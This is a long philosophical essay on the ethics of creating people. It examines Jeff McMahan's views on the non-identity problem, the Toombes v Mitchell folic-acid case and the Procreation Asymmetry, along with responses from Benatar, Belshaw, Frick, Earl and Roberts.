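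McMahan admits he can't explain why person-affecting reasons are far stronger than impersonal reasons in some cases and hardly stronger in others. He thinks, for instance, that the reason to save someone's life is much stronger than any impersonal reason to create a person. Until someone explains the variation, the Encompassing Account mostly records our judgements about cases. But it does show that we can accept an impersonal explanation of the Preconception Case without accepting one for every case.

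### Shorter lives and climate change

In *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, McMahan (2021) goes further and argues against the claim that the objections are equally strong. The paper considers catastrophic climate change a century from now. McMahan assumes that the policies needed to prevent it would lead to an entirely different future population, and that most people would have lives worth living either way.

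To find the objection to causing climate change, McMahan compares two couples. In Fertility Pill, a couple can have a child only if the woman takes a drug that will kill the child at the age of 60. In Pleasure Pill, a couple take a drug that makes sex more enjoyable. They have to wait a few hours for it to work, so they conceive a different child than they otherwise would have, and the drug is highly likely to kill this child at 60. The first couple seem to do nothing wrong, while the second couple seem to act wrongly, although the drugs have the same effect on the two children. The important difference is that the second couple could easily have had a different child whose life would not have been cut short. McMahan concludes that the objection to causing climate change is likewise that less well-off people will exist when better-off people could have existed instead.

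McMahan tests whether the objection is stronger when we also cause the conditions that make those people's lives worse. He imagines a woman in a closed society where environmental conditions kill everyone born there by the age of 60. If she escapes, she will need the fertility pill to conceive, and the pill will kill her child at 60. He thinks even a slight advantage in escaping would justify doing so, although her own act would then cause her child's death. If he is right, it matters little whether she causes the early death or merely has a child who will die early.

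McMahan finds the No-Difference View compelling when he thinks about climate change, but other cases make him doubt it. In Twenty Murders, a man is about to kill 20 innocent people who are 50 and would otherwise live to 80. The only way to stop him is to kill him in a way that also kills an innocent bystander. In Twenty Shorter Lives, the man is about to do something that will cause 20 people to exist and also cause them to die at 50. If he is stopped, 20 different people will exist instead and live to 80. Again, the only way to stop him will kill a bystander. McMahan thinks that killing the bystander is justified in Twenty Murders but doubts that it is in Twenty Shorter Lives. This matters in practice because a war to stop one large state from ruining the climate would resemble Twenty Shorter Lives on a vast scale.

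A second argument involves no bystander. Suppose you can either save a 50-year-old, who will then live to 80, or cause a person who will live to 80 to exist instead of a different person who would live to 50. Each choice makes a difference of 30 years of good life. If the No-Difference View is right, it doesn't matter which you choose, but McMahan thinks you have a stronger reason to save the existing person. He then considers killing instead of saving. Killing a 50-year-old who would have lived to 80 seems far worse than causing someone who will live to 50 to exist instead of someone who would have lived to 80.

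Parfit's defenders can object that killing is wrong for reasons unrelated to well-being. McMahan replies that the No-Difference View covers these reasons too. Parfit said that the objection is as strong as it would be if the act were worse for the person, and McMahan argues that in that case the act would also violate the person's rights. But this attributes a lot to Parfit's claim, since Parfit left rights outside his account of beneficence. The rescue is a better test because it does not involve killing anyone, and I find it hard to think of a reason to be indifferent between the two options.

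The rescue shows that the No-Difference View is not true in general, but it is weaker evidence about injuring a fetus. A 50-year-old has plans, attachments and a past that a fetus lacks, and these may be why saving the 50-year-old matters more. In *Compensation for Wrongful Life?*, a later, unfinished draft, McMahan accepts that the No-Difference View holds for some individuals, including sentient beings with no psychological connections to their past or future. A fetus in the eighth month presumably has very few such connections. The moral difference between injuring it and conceiving a disabled child may therefore be much smaller than the difference between killing an adult and creating a person with a shorter life.

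McMahan is troubled by his conclusion about climate change, which he calls tentative, and says he would be happy to be proved wrong. He considers a way to avoid it suggested by Michael Otsuka, who also rejects the No-Difference View. One person's emissions do little to change who will exist, so most of the harm they do leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been. John Broome estimated that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a developed country shorten other people's lives by about four months in total over a century. McMahan answers that, among ten billion people, this comes to a thousandth of a second each, which gives nobody a serious complaint. Policies that do serious damage, however, also change who will exist.

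### Toombes v Mitchell

An English court decided a case much like these. In February 2001, Caroline Toombes saw her GP, Philip Mitchell, for advice before trying to conceive. Doctors at the time were supposed to recommend folic acid before conception and for the first 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of spina bifida and similar defects. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Toombes v Mitchell* (2021), an account by the family's barrister, Mitchell told her that she did not need the supplement if she had a good diet, and that she did not need to delay trying to conceive. Her daughter Evie, who was born that November with a form of spina bifida, later sued him.

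In *Toombes v Mitchell* (2020), Mrs Justice Lambert first had to decide whether the law allowed such a claim, assuming that Evie's version of events was true. Both sides agreed for this purpose that, with proper advice, her mother would have waited some weeks before conceiving and had "a genetically different person", without the defect. Mitchell's lawyers argued that Evie was therefore complaining about her own existence. In 1982 the Court of Appeal had rejected a claim by a girl whose mother caught rubella while pregnant. The girl said doctors should have given her mother the chance to end the pregnancy. The judges appealed to the sanctity of life, and said they could not measure damages by comparing the girl's life with non-existence.

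Lambert allowed Evie's claim because of the wording of the Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976. Where something affects the mother during pregnancy, section 1(2)(b) requires the child to have disabilities "which would not otherwise have been present". Section 1(2)(a), which covers events that affect a parent's ability to have a healthy child, contains no such requirement, so a child suing under it need not show that they would have existed without the negligence. The relevant event here was sexual intercourse while the mother was short of folic acid. Damages would follow the ordinary rules for personal injury. The Law Commission, whose report led to the Act, had recommended comparing the child in comparable cases with how they would have been without the disability.

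The Act thus avoids the non-identity problem without solving it. It compares Evie with a healthy version of herself, who would not have existed even with better advice. Lambert added that a child who inherited a genetic disability after a doctor wrongly reassured the parents about their genes would have no claim, because the parents could not have conceived a healthy child whatever the circumstances of the intercourse. This example resembles the Preconception Case, although McMahan's couple could have had a healthy child with a clinic's help.

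Judge Coe decided the facts at a second hearing in 2021. *Case of Note*, from NHS Resolution, the body that handles claims against the health service, reports that she believed the mother over the doctor, who could not remember the appointment and relied on a brief note. She found that Mrs Toombes was not yet pregnant at the appointment and, with proper advice, would have delayed conception and probably had a healthy child. On 1 December she held Mitchell liable. Pulse's *GP who lost folic acid legal case will not appeal verdict* reported two weeks later that there would be no appeal.

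Mitchell's side argued that Mrs Toombes was probably already pregnant when he saw her. McMahan calls this self-defeating, because if Evie already existed as an embryo, supplements might have prevented her own spina bifida, and the bad advice would have been worse for her. But the argument made more legal sense than he allows. If her mother was already pregnant, Evie would have had to show that taking folic acid after the appointment would have prevented her disability, and 39 Essex Chambers notes that the case was not about that question.

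### What the doctor owes

McMahan thinks that, on the facts the court accepted, Mitchell acted wrongly, and he uses what he calls the Selection Principle to explain why. According to this principle, when someone is going to come into existence and we can determine who it will be, we have a moral reason to choose whichever individual would be better off, other things being equal. Unlike Parfit's principle, the Selection Principle is about reasons for action, and the reason need not be impersonal. It may be a reason to give a greater noncomparative benefit to one possible person rather than a smaller benefit to another.

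The principle does not explain why Mitchell should pay Evie. She is a successful show jumper whose life is well worth living, and she would not exist if he had given the right advice. McMahan calls her the "accidental beneficiary" of his negligence.

A supporter of the No-Difference View might compare Evie with a child who was already an embryo when a doctor gave the same bad advice. The right advice would have prevented that child's spina bifida. It seems unfair that one child should receive millions of pounds and the other nothing because of a few weeks' difference in timing. Perhaps Evie could claim enough compensation to make her as well off as the sibling her mother would otherwise have had.

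McMahan replies that too many people would then have claims. In an example from Parfit, a 14-year-old girl has a child and gives it a bad start in life, when she could have waited and given a different child a better one. Her child would have a claim against her. McMahan also imagines a woman who chooses an ugly man to father her child on a whim, when equally suitable and better-looking men have offered. It seems absurd that she owes her unattractive child damages. But if she had a good-looking child and disfigured it on a whim, that child would have a much stronger claim, even if the two children ended up looking the same. These examples count against the view that both children have equally strong claims, though McMahan notes that there may still be a weaker claim when nobody has been made worse off.

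He also gives an argument for Evie's claim. A careless taxi driver crashes on the way to the airport and breaks his passenger's arm. She misses her flight, which crashes on take-off and kills everyone on board. The driver has accidentally saved her life, but he still seems to owe her damages. Likewise, Mitchell may be responsible for the spina bifida without being able to take credit for the good life that came with it. The comparison helps to show that someone can owe damages for an act that was not worse for the victim. It doesn't settle how much Mitchell owes, because the passenger can be restored to her condition before the injury, whereas Evie had no earlier condition to which she could be restored.

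Near the end of the draft, McMahan suggests that the answer may depend on the kind of bad effect. Many people think that the reason not to create a miserable person is as strong as the reason not to make an existing person equally miserable, but that the reason to benefit someone is weaker when the benefit is being caused to exist. If they are right, the No-Difference View applies to suffering but not to missing goods. Evie has to use a feeding tube, which denies her the pleasure of eating. She would have a weaker claim for that loss than a child who could have been born without the condition, but an equally strong claim for repeated episodes of suffering.

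Applying this distinction to the two Negligent Physicians gives a different result from the one McMahan accepted as possible in the 1990s, that their conduct was equally bad. He describes the child in the Preconception Case as drastically limited in the goods its life can contain, and says little about suffering. If the main effect of the impairment is to limit those goods, injuring the fetus is worse than botching the screening.

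## Whether there is a reason to create good lives

Many people think that we have less reason to create good lives than to benefit people who will exist anyway. It is harder to say whether we have any reason to create them at all, and the choice between a healthy child and a disabled one raises that question. In "Wrongful Life", McMahan imagines a couple with three options: having a Happy Child, a Less Happy Child whose life would still be worth living, or No Child. The Impersonal Comparative Principle implies that having the Less Happy Child is worse than having the Happy Child. Since the Less Happy Child's life wouldn't be bad, the reason seems to be that the Happy Child's life would add more good to the world. But having the Happy Child would also add more good than having No Child, so it seems better for the same reason.

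Someone might object that the principle compares how well off two children would be, and that if the couple have No Child, there is nobody to compare with the Happy Child. McMahan answers that this makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint, where saying that the Happy Child is better off just means that the outcome contains more good. Having the Happy Child also results in more good than having No Child.

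Most people instead think that a couple who are going to have a child have a reason to have the happier of the children they could have, but that nobody has a reason to have a child just because the child would be happy. Two analogies might show how both beliefs could be true.

### Arms and apples

In a 1982 example of Parfit's, you can do nothing, save one of a stranger's arms by making a great sacrifice, or save both arms by making the same sacrifice. You may do nothing, but if you decide to help, it would be wrong to save only one arm. Having children might be similar, in that a couple may have No Child but may not choose the Less Happy Child over the Happy Child.

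McMahan replies that you have a strong reason to save both arms rather than neither, and that only the sacrifice involved excuses you. If helping required no sacrifice, you would have to save both. So if the analogy holds, there is also a strong reason to have a Happy Child, though the burdens on the parents often outweigh it. Parfit used the example for a different purpose, but he too appealed to the sacrifice involved to explain why most of us have no duty to have unwanted children.

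In the other analogy, which Jonathan Glover suggested in 1977, someone who always picks the best apples need not pick as many as possible. McMahan accepts this, but points out that we pick apples because people want to eat them. If nobody had any use for apples, there would be no reason to pick good ones over bad. Similarly, if there were no reason to create happy people, it is hard to see why there would be a reason to create happier people rather than less happy ones.

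Both analogies fail because they involve things we already have some reason to do. A better analogy would be something we have no reason to start, but have reason to do well once we start.

### The Asymmetry

The common view holds that if a person's life would be miserable, that is a moral reason not to create them. It also holds that if their life would be worth living, that alone is no reason to create them, though there is no general reason against creating them either. McMahan named this view the Asymmetry in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), though Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, credits Jan Narveson with formulating it in 1967.

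In the 2009 chapter, McMahan asks how the good and bad things in a life must count for both claims to be true. The claims can't both be true if the bad things count against creating someone and the good things don't count at all. Every life contains some pain, so there would then be a presumption against having any child. That presumption contradicts the second claim, and McMahan objected to the harm-based approach because it implied the same thing.

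McMahan distinguishes two functions of the good things in a possible life. Their cancelling function is to offset the bad things in the same life, and their reason-giving function is to count in favour of creating that life. The Asymmetry requires them to have only the cancelling function. They can make it permissible to create someone, but they never give us a reason to do so, however far they outweigh the bad things.

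McMahan finds it ad hoc to claim that the good in a possible person's life can offset the harms in it but gives us no reason to create that person. When we decide how to treat existing people, the good we can do them both offsets harms and gives us reasons to act. McMahan can't explain why it should only offset harms when we decide whether to create someone, and he knows of nobody who has tried. He allows that the distinction between the two functions may be incoherent, but he doesn't see how the Asymmetry could make sense without it.

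Most people think that harming someone is worse than failing to give them an equally large benefit, and this more familiar moral difference might help here. Creating a miserable person harms that person noncomparatively, while not creating a happy person is a failure to confer a noncomparative benefit. The objection that nobody misses out when a happy person isn't created would also undermine the reason against creating miserable people, since nobody is spared harm when a miserable person isn't created. McMahan therefore treats the two cases of not creating someone alike.

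Even so, the difference between harming and not benefiting is too small to support the Asymmetry. People who accept this difference usually think that there is a reason to benefit others, but that it is weaker than the reason not to harm them. Applied to procreation, this view supports only the Weak Asymmetry, on which there is a reason to create good lives, but it is weaker than the reason not to create equally bad ones.

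### Five views compared

McMahan compares these two views with three symmetrical ones. The table applies all five to a life with 60 units of good and 40 of bad, and to one with 40 of good and 60 of bad. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from McMahan. They leave out effects on other people and, for the Weak Asymmetry, count net good at half its value.

| View | Role of the goods in a possible life | 60 good, 40 bad | 40 good, 60 bad |
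|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Cancel bads, but give no reason to create | No reason either way | Reason against, strength 20 |
| Weak Asymmetry | Cancel bads and give a weaker reason to create | Reason for, strength 10 | Reason against, strength 20 |
| Individual-Affecting Symmetry | None, and bads have none either | No reason either way | No reason either way |
| Antinatalist Symmetry | None, though bads count in full | Reason against, strength 40 | Reason against, strength 60 |
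| Impersonal Symmetry | Cancel bads and give a full reason to create | Reason for, strength 20 | Reason against, strength 20 |

The Individual-Affecting Symmetry follows if every moral reason depends on whether an act is better or worse for someone. Creating a person is neither better nor worse for that person, so on this view we would have no reason not to create even a life of pure agony. Some early critics of Parfit accepted this, arguing that we would have to end such a life as soon as it began. McMahan answers that we cannot always do this before the child has suffered greatly.

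McMahan interprets David Benatar's argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) as the Antinatalist Symmetry. Benatar claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. It follows that the pleasures in a possible life can't make up for its pains. Benatar rejects McMahan's interpretation and says that the reason against creating unhappy people rests on their own interests. As evidence that absent pleasures are not bad, he points out that we don't feel regret for the sake of happy people who never existed. But as McMahan notes, we can't feel relief for the sake of miserable people who never existed either.

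McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, adds a case that directly tests whether the goods in a life can cancel its bads. In this case, you can give birth control to only one of two couples. One couple would have a child who lives for about two years in constant pain, with almost no pleasure. The other would have a child who lives happily for more than 80 years, but whose total pain would be slightly greater than the first child's. If the goods in a life cancel none of its bads, you should give the birth control to the couple who would have the happy child. McMahan doubts that even Benatar can accept this.

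Goods might cancel bads at less than full value. Most people think it is wrong to deliberately harm someone without their consent in order to give them a benefit only as large as the harm. If something similar is true of creating people, the good in a life has to exceed the bad by some margin to cancel it. Suppose goods count at 80 per cent of their value when they cancel bads. A life with 45 units of good and 40 of bad is worth living, but its goods cancel only 36 units of bad, which leaves 4 units that count against creating it. Cancelling all 40 would take at least 50 units of good.

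A discount of this kind can lead to what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls a Sadistic Conclusion. On the same figures, a miserable life with 40 units of good and 60 of bad has 28 uncancelled units of bad. Eight lives that are worth living, with 4 uncancelled units each, have 32 in total. If we add up the reasons, there is a stronger reason against creating those eight people than against creating the one miserable person. In 2013, McMahan preferred to discount only the reason-giving weight of goods, which avoids this result.

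### The Symmetry Argument

If goods and bads work in the same way, we arrive at the Impersonal Symmetry. McMahan's argument for it, which he first gave in his 1986 doctoral dissertation, has six steps:

1. Creating a miserable person is bad for that person. It harms them noncomparatively, though never existing would not have been better for them.
2. We have an impersonal reason not to do what is noncomparatively bad for someone.
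3. So we have a reason not to create a miserable person.
4. Creating a happy person is good for that person. It benefits them noncomparatively, though never existing would not have been worse for them.
5. We have an equally strong impersonal reason to do what is noncomparatively good for someone to the same degree.
6. So we have a reason to create a happy person.

The first three steps give a natural explanation of why it is wrong to create miserable people, and the last three repeat them for happy people. Anyone who accepts the first half but not the second has to reject step 5 or explain what makes goods different. Claiming only that the reason to create happy people is weaker than the reason not to create miserable people does not save the Asymmetry, because it still leaves some reason to create happy people.

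In 2009, McMahan thought we had to resist the argument because its implications were unacceptable. Creating a person would usually do more good than saving one, because it makes possible the goods of a whole life rather than only those of the remaining years. Since death takes away goods and isn't itself a form of suffering, failing to create a happy person might even be worse, in impersonal terms, than killing someone.

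The implications for abortion are also hard to accept. On McMahan's view of when we begin to exist, an early abortion kills nobody like us, which usually counts in favour of allowing it. But "Wrongful Life" describes a case in which a couple end an early pregnancy and the good and bad effects on everyone else balance out, so the only difference is that a happy person will not exist. If that makes the outcome worse, there is a moral objection to the abortion, and to contraception and celibacy.

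Measuring outcomes by people's average well-being would avoid some of these results, since a child who is less happy than average would not improve the outcome. McMahan points out that this depends on how the child's happiness happens to compare with the average. If the child would be happier than average, the objection to the abortion returns.

The difference between harming and benefiting explains why creating a miserable person is worse than not creating a happy one. It doesn't explain why saving a life matters more than creating one, because failing to do either is a failure to benefit. To explain that, McMahan again relies on the greater strength of some person-affecting reasons. Together, this difference in strength and the difference between harming and benefiting support a version of the Weak Asymmetry.

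That makes the implications milder but does not remove them. We would still have more reason to create a large enough number of happy people than to save one existing person's life, and there would still be a presumption against abortion. McMahan concluded in 2009 that perhaps only the Asymmetry fits our strongest intuitions, but that we were unlikely to find a convincing defence of it.

### Why McMahan came to accept a reason

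By 2013 McMahan had given up the half of the Asymmetry that says we have no reason to create good lives. Suppose you can choose which of two people will exist, one who would live to 80 or one who would live to 60. Both would be equally happy while alive. There seems to be a reason to choose the longer life, because of the good things in the extra 20 years. If goods could only cancel bads, these extra goods would make no difference, because the goods of the shorter life already outweigh its bads. So the extra goods must themselves give us a reason to choose the longer life.

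Someone might say that you have a reason to create a longer-lived person rather than a shorter-lived one only if somebody is going to exist anyway. But if you decide on a whim to create someone, it is puzzling how the whim could give you a reason to create the longer-lived person when you had no such reason before.

McMahan also offers a more formal argument. Suppose someone else can create either a person who will live to 80 or nobody, and that this life would be just as good as the 80-year life in your choice between a 60-year life and an 80-year life. If creating nobody is no worse than creating the 80-year life, and the 60-year life is worse than the 80-year life, then the 60-year life seems to be worse than creating nobody. But a happy life of 60 years isn't worse than no life at all, so McMahan concludes that creating nobody must be worse than creating the 80-year life.

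This argument works only if the comparisons are precise. A great novelist may be neither better nor worse than a great composer without being exactly as good. A slightly worse novelist might still be no worse than the composer. Likewise, the 60-year life could be worse than the 80-year life without being worse than creating nobody. McMahan isn't sure whether the comparisons are imprecise in this way. If they are, his argument fails. He then has to rely on the weaker point that it seems arbitrary for goods to matter when choosing between more and less of them but not between some and none.

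McMahan also appeals to human extinction, which most people think would be a terrible tragedy. This is partly because of how it would affect the last generation and the meaning of what earlier generations did. But he thinks much of the loss is the vast number of good lives that would never begin.

If there is a reason to create good lives, we again have to compare creating people with saving them. If you can save a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, nobody thinks you should instead create someone who will live to 60. McMahan can explain this by giving noncomparative benefits less weight than comparative ones. But suppose the new person would live to 80 and the existing person would gain only two years. If noncomparative benefits had half weight, the new life would still count as much as 40 extra years for the existing person, so creating it would seem better. McMahan also admits that a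 reason to create good lives may lead to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

### The reply to Belshaw

In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) defends the same position against Christopher Belshaw, who accepts the Asymmetry but thinks having children is wrong unless other people's interests justify it. On Belshaw's view, suffering always gives us a reason to prevent it, but pleasures and other goods give us reasons only if someone desires them. The pleasures in an infant's future therefore can't make up for its pains.

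McMahan tests this with a couple who are eager to have a child. If they conceive now, their child will have almost no sense of smell and will enjoy food less. If the woman first takes a medication for six weeks, they will have a different child with a normal sense of smell. Most people think they should wait, although the only expected difference between the two lives is that one contains more pleasure. On Belshaw's view they have no reason to wait, because the child who would enjoy the extra pleasure doesn't exist and so can't desire it.

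McMahan ranks four kinds of reason by strength when the amounts of good and harm are equal. The strongest is the reason not to make an existing or future person worse off, closely followed by the reason not to create a person who will suffer. The third is the reason to make someone better off, and the weakest is the reason to create someone who will enjoy a good life. As in his draft on compensation, whether anyone would be worse off matters much more for benefits than for harms.

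He admits that this ranking also has awkward results. It implies that there is more reason to create a happy child instead of none than to create a happier child instead of a fairly happy one, because the first choice adds more good. Most people think the reverse, including many who accept a reason to create happy people. He still thinks this view of procreation is the most plausible, and that common intuitions on the subject are too confused for any view to fit them all.

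### Frick's conditional reasons

The analogy with promising may succeed where those with arms and apples failed. We have a reason to keep any promise we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, compares procreating to promising. He holds that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and denies that we should promote well-being by producing as much of it as possible.

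Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, describe Frick's principle as a "wide-scope" conditional. Roughly, we have a reason to make sure that if we create someone, their life is worth living. Creating a miserable person goes against this reason, while we can satisfy it either by creating a happy person or by creating nobody.

This is a good answer to McMahan's puzzle about the whim, since a promise made on a whim also creates a reason that didn't exist before. But the rough principle doesn't yet explain why a couple should have the Happy Child rather than the Less Happy Child, since both would have lives worth living. Frick wants his theory to solve the non-identity problem as well, so he needs a further conditional reason to favour the better-off child.

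Critics question both the theory and the analogies. Bykvist and Campbell criticize Frick's account but find it more plausible than earlier ones. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons to produce valuable states with reasons that concern the individuals in them. Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies fail, and that we can't infer that there is no reason to create happy people just because beneficence means acting for people's sake. He doesn't reject the Asymmetry, however, and offers his own explanation of it in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem* (2023).

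### Earl on beginning and finishing

Earl thinks the problem is the word "create". He imagines Anjali, who knows that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway because she wants to experience discovering that she is pregnant, and she ends the pregnancy in the first trimester, as planned. She may have done something wrong, but nobody has had a miserable life or been at much risk of one.

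Earl therefore splits creation into stages. In his view, we have a strong reason not to finish creating a person who would be miserable, but no reason to begin creating a person who would be happy. By the time we can finish creating someone, an actual individual already exists, or one will exist and suffer if we go on. Earl concludes that his version of the asymmetry is consistent even with the view that only actual people matter morally. It also allows that a pregnant woman may have some reason to continue her pregnancy because her child would be happy.

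The hardest case for Earl is a dying scientist with a machine that can combine a sperm and an egg and gestate the embryo until birth. If he switches it on, it will produce a miserable child, and nobody will be able to stop it. He should obviously leave it off, but Earl's principle gives him no reason to, because nobody exists yet whom he could finish creating. Earl accepts this for the sake of consistency and suggests other objections to starting the machine, such as that it would add unnecessary suffering to the universe. But if that suffering counts against starting the machine even though nobody yet exists to experience it, we again have to ask why future happiness can't count in favour of starting a machine that would produce a happy child.

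### Roberts on losses

Melinda Roberts accepts that people who might never exist matter morally, but denies that all of their losses do. On her view, which she used to call variabilism, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. A miserable child's loss therefore counts, because the child exists in the outcome where its life goes badly, but the loss of a child who would have been happy but is never conceived does not. Unlike McMahan, Roberts thinks that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

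Earl, following Frick, objects that this is ad hoc because its only support is the pair of intuitions it is meant to explain. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, replies that the distinction is plausible in its own right, since our parents had to do well by us once they had us but never had to have us. She adds that McMahan can't refute her view by pointing out how similar the happy and miserable children are, because her view identifies a difference between them. This shows that the Symmetry Argument doesn't settle the matter, but not that the difference is morally important, which McMahan doubts.

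Roberts also discusses McMahan's case of settling a distant planet. Most of the vast number of people who would live there would have good lives, but it is statistically certain that some would be miserable. If the happy lives give us no reason to settle the planet, the miserable ones seem to make settling it wrong. Roberts agrees that settling it is permissible, but her reason is that each possible settler has a very good chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one, not that some people's happiness makes up for other people's misery. We may take similar risks for a child of our own if doing nothing would leave the child with a life no better than neutral.

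This explains the permission without giving up the Asymmetry, since each person's possible goods offset only their own possible bads. One drawback is that, on Roberts's view, people may settle the planet even though the outcome is worse than if it stayed empty. Her explanation also depends on not knowing who will be miserable, because anyone we could identify in advance would no longer have good prospects.

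Roberts has her own objection to views that merely discount the reason to create good lives. Suppose you let a kitten in your hands suffer. If there is some reason to create happy kittens, it seems that creating enough of them could make up for that suffering. Roberts doubts that twenty would, or any other number, and she says the same about mistreating a child and then having twenty more. McMahan can answer that harming matters much more than failing to benefit, but unless the difference is unlimited, some number of happy lives would still be enough.

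McMahan has not settled how strong the reason to create well-off people is. In a 2024 paper on extinction, which Roberts quotes, he describes a dilemma. If the reason is weak, there is only a weak reason to have a better-off child instead of a less well-off one, and less reason to prevent extinction than many of us believe. If the reason is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.
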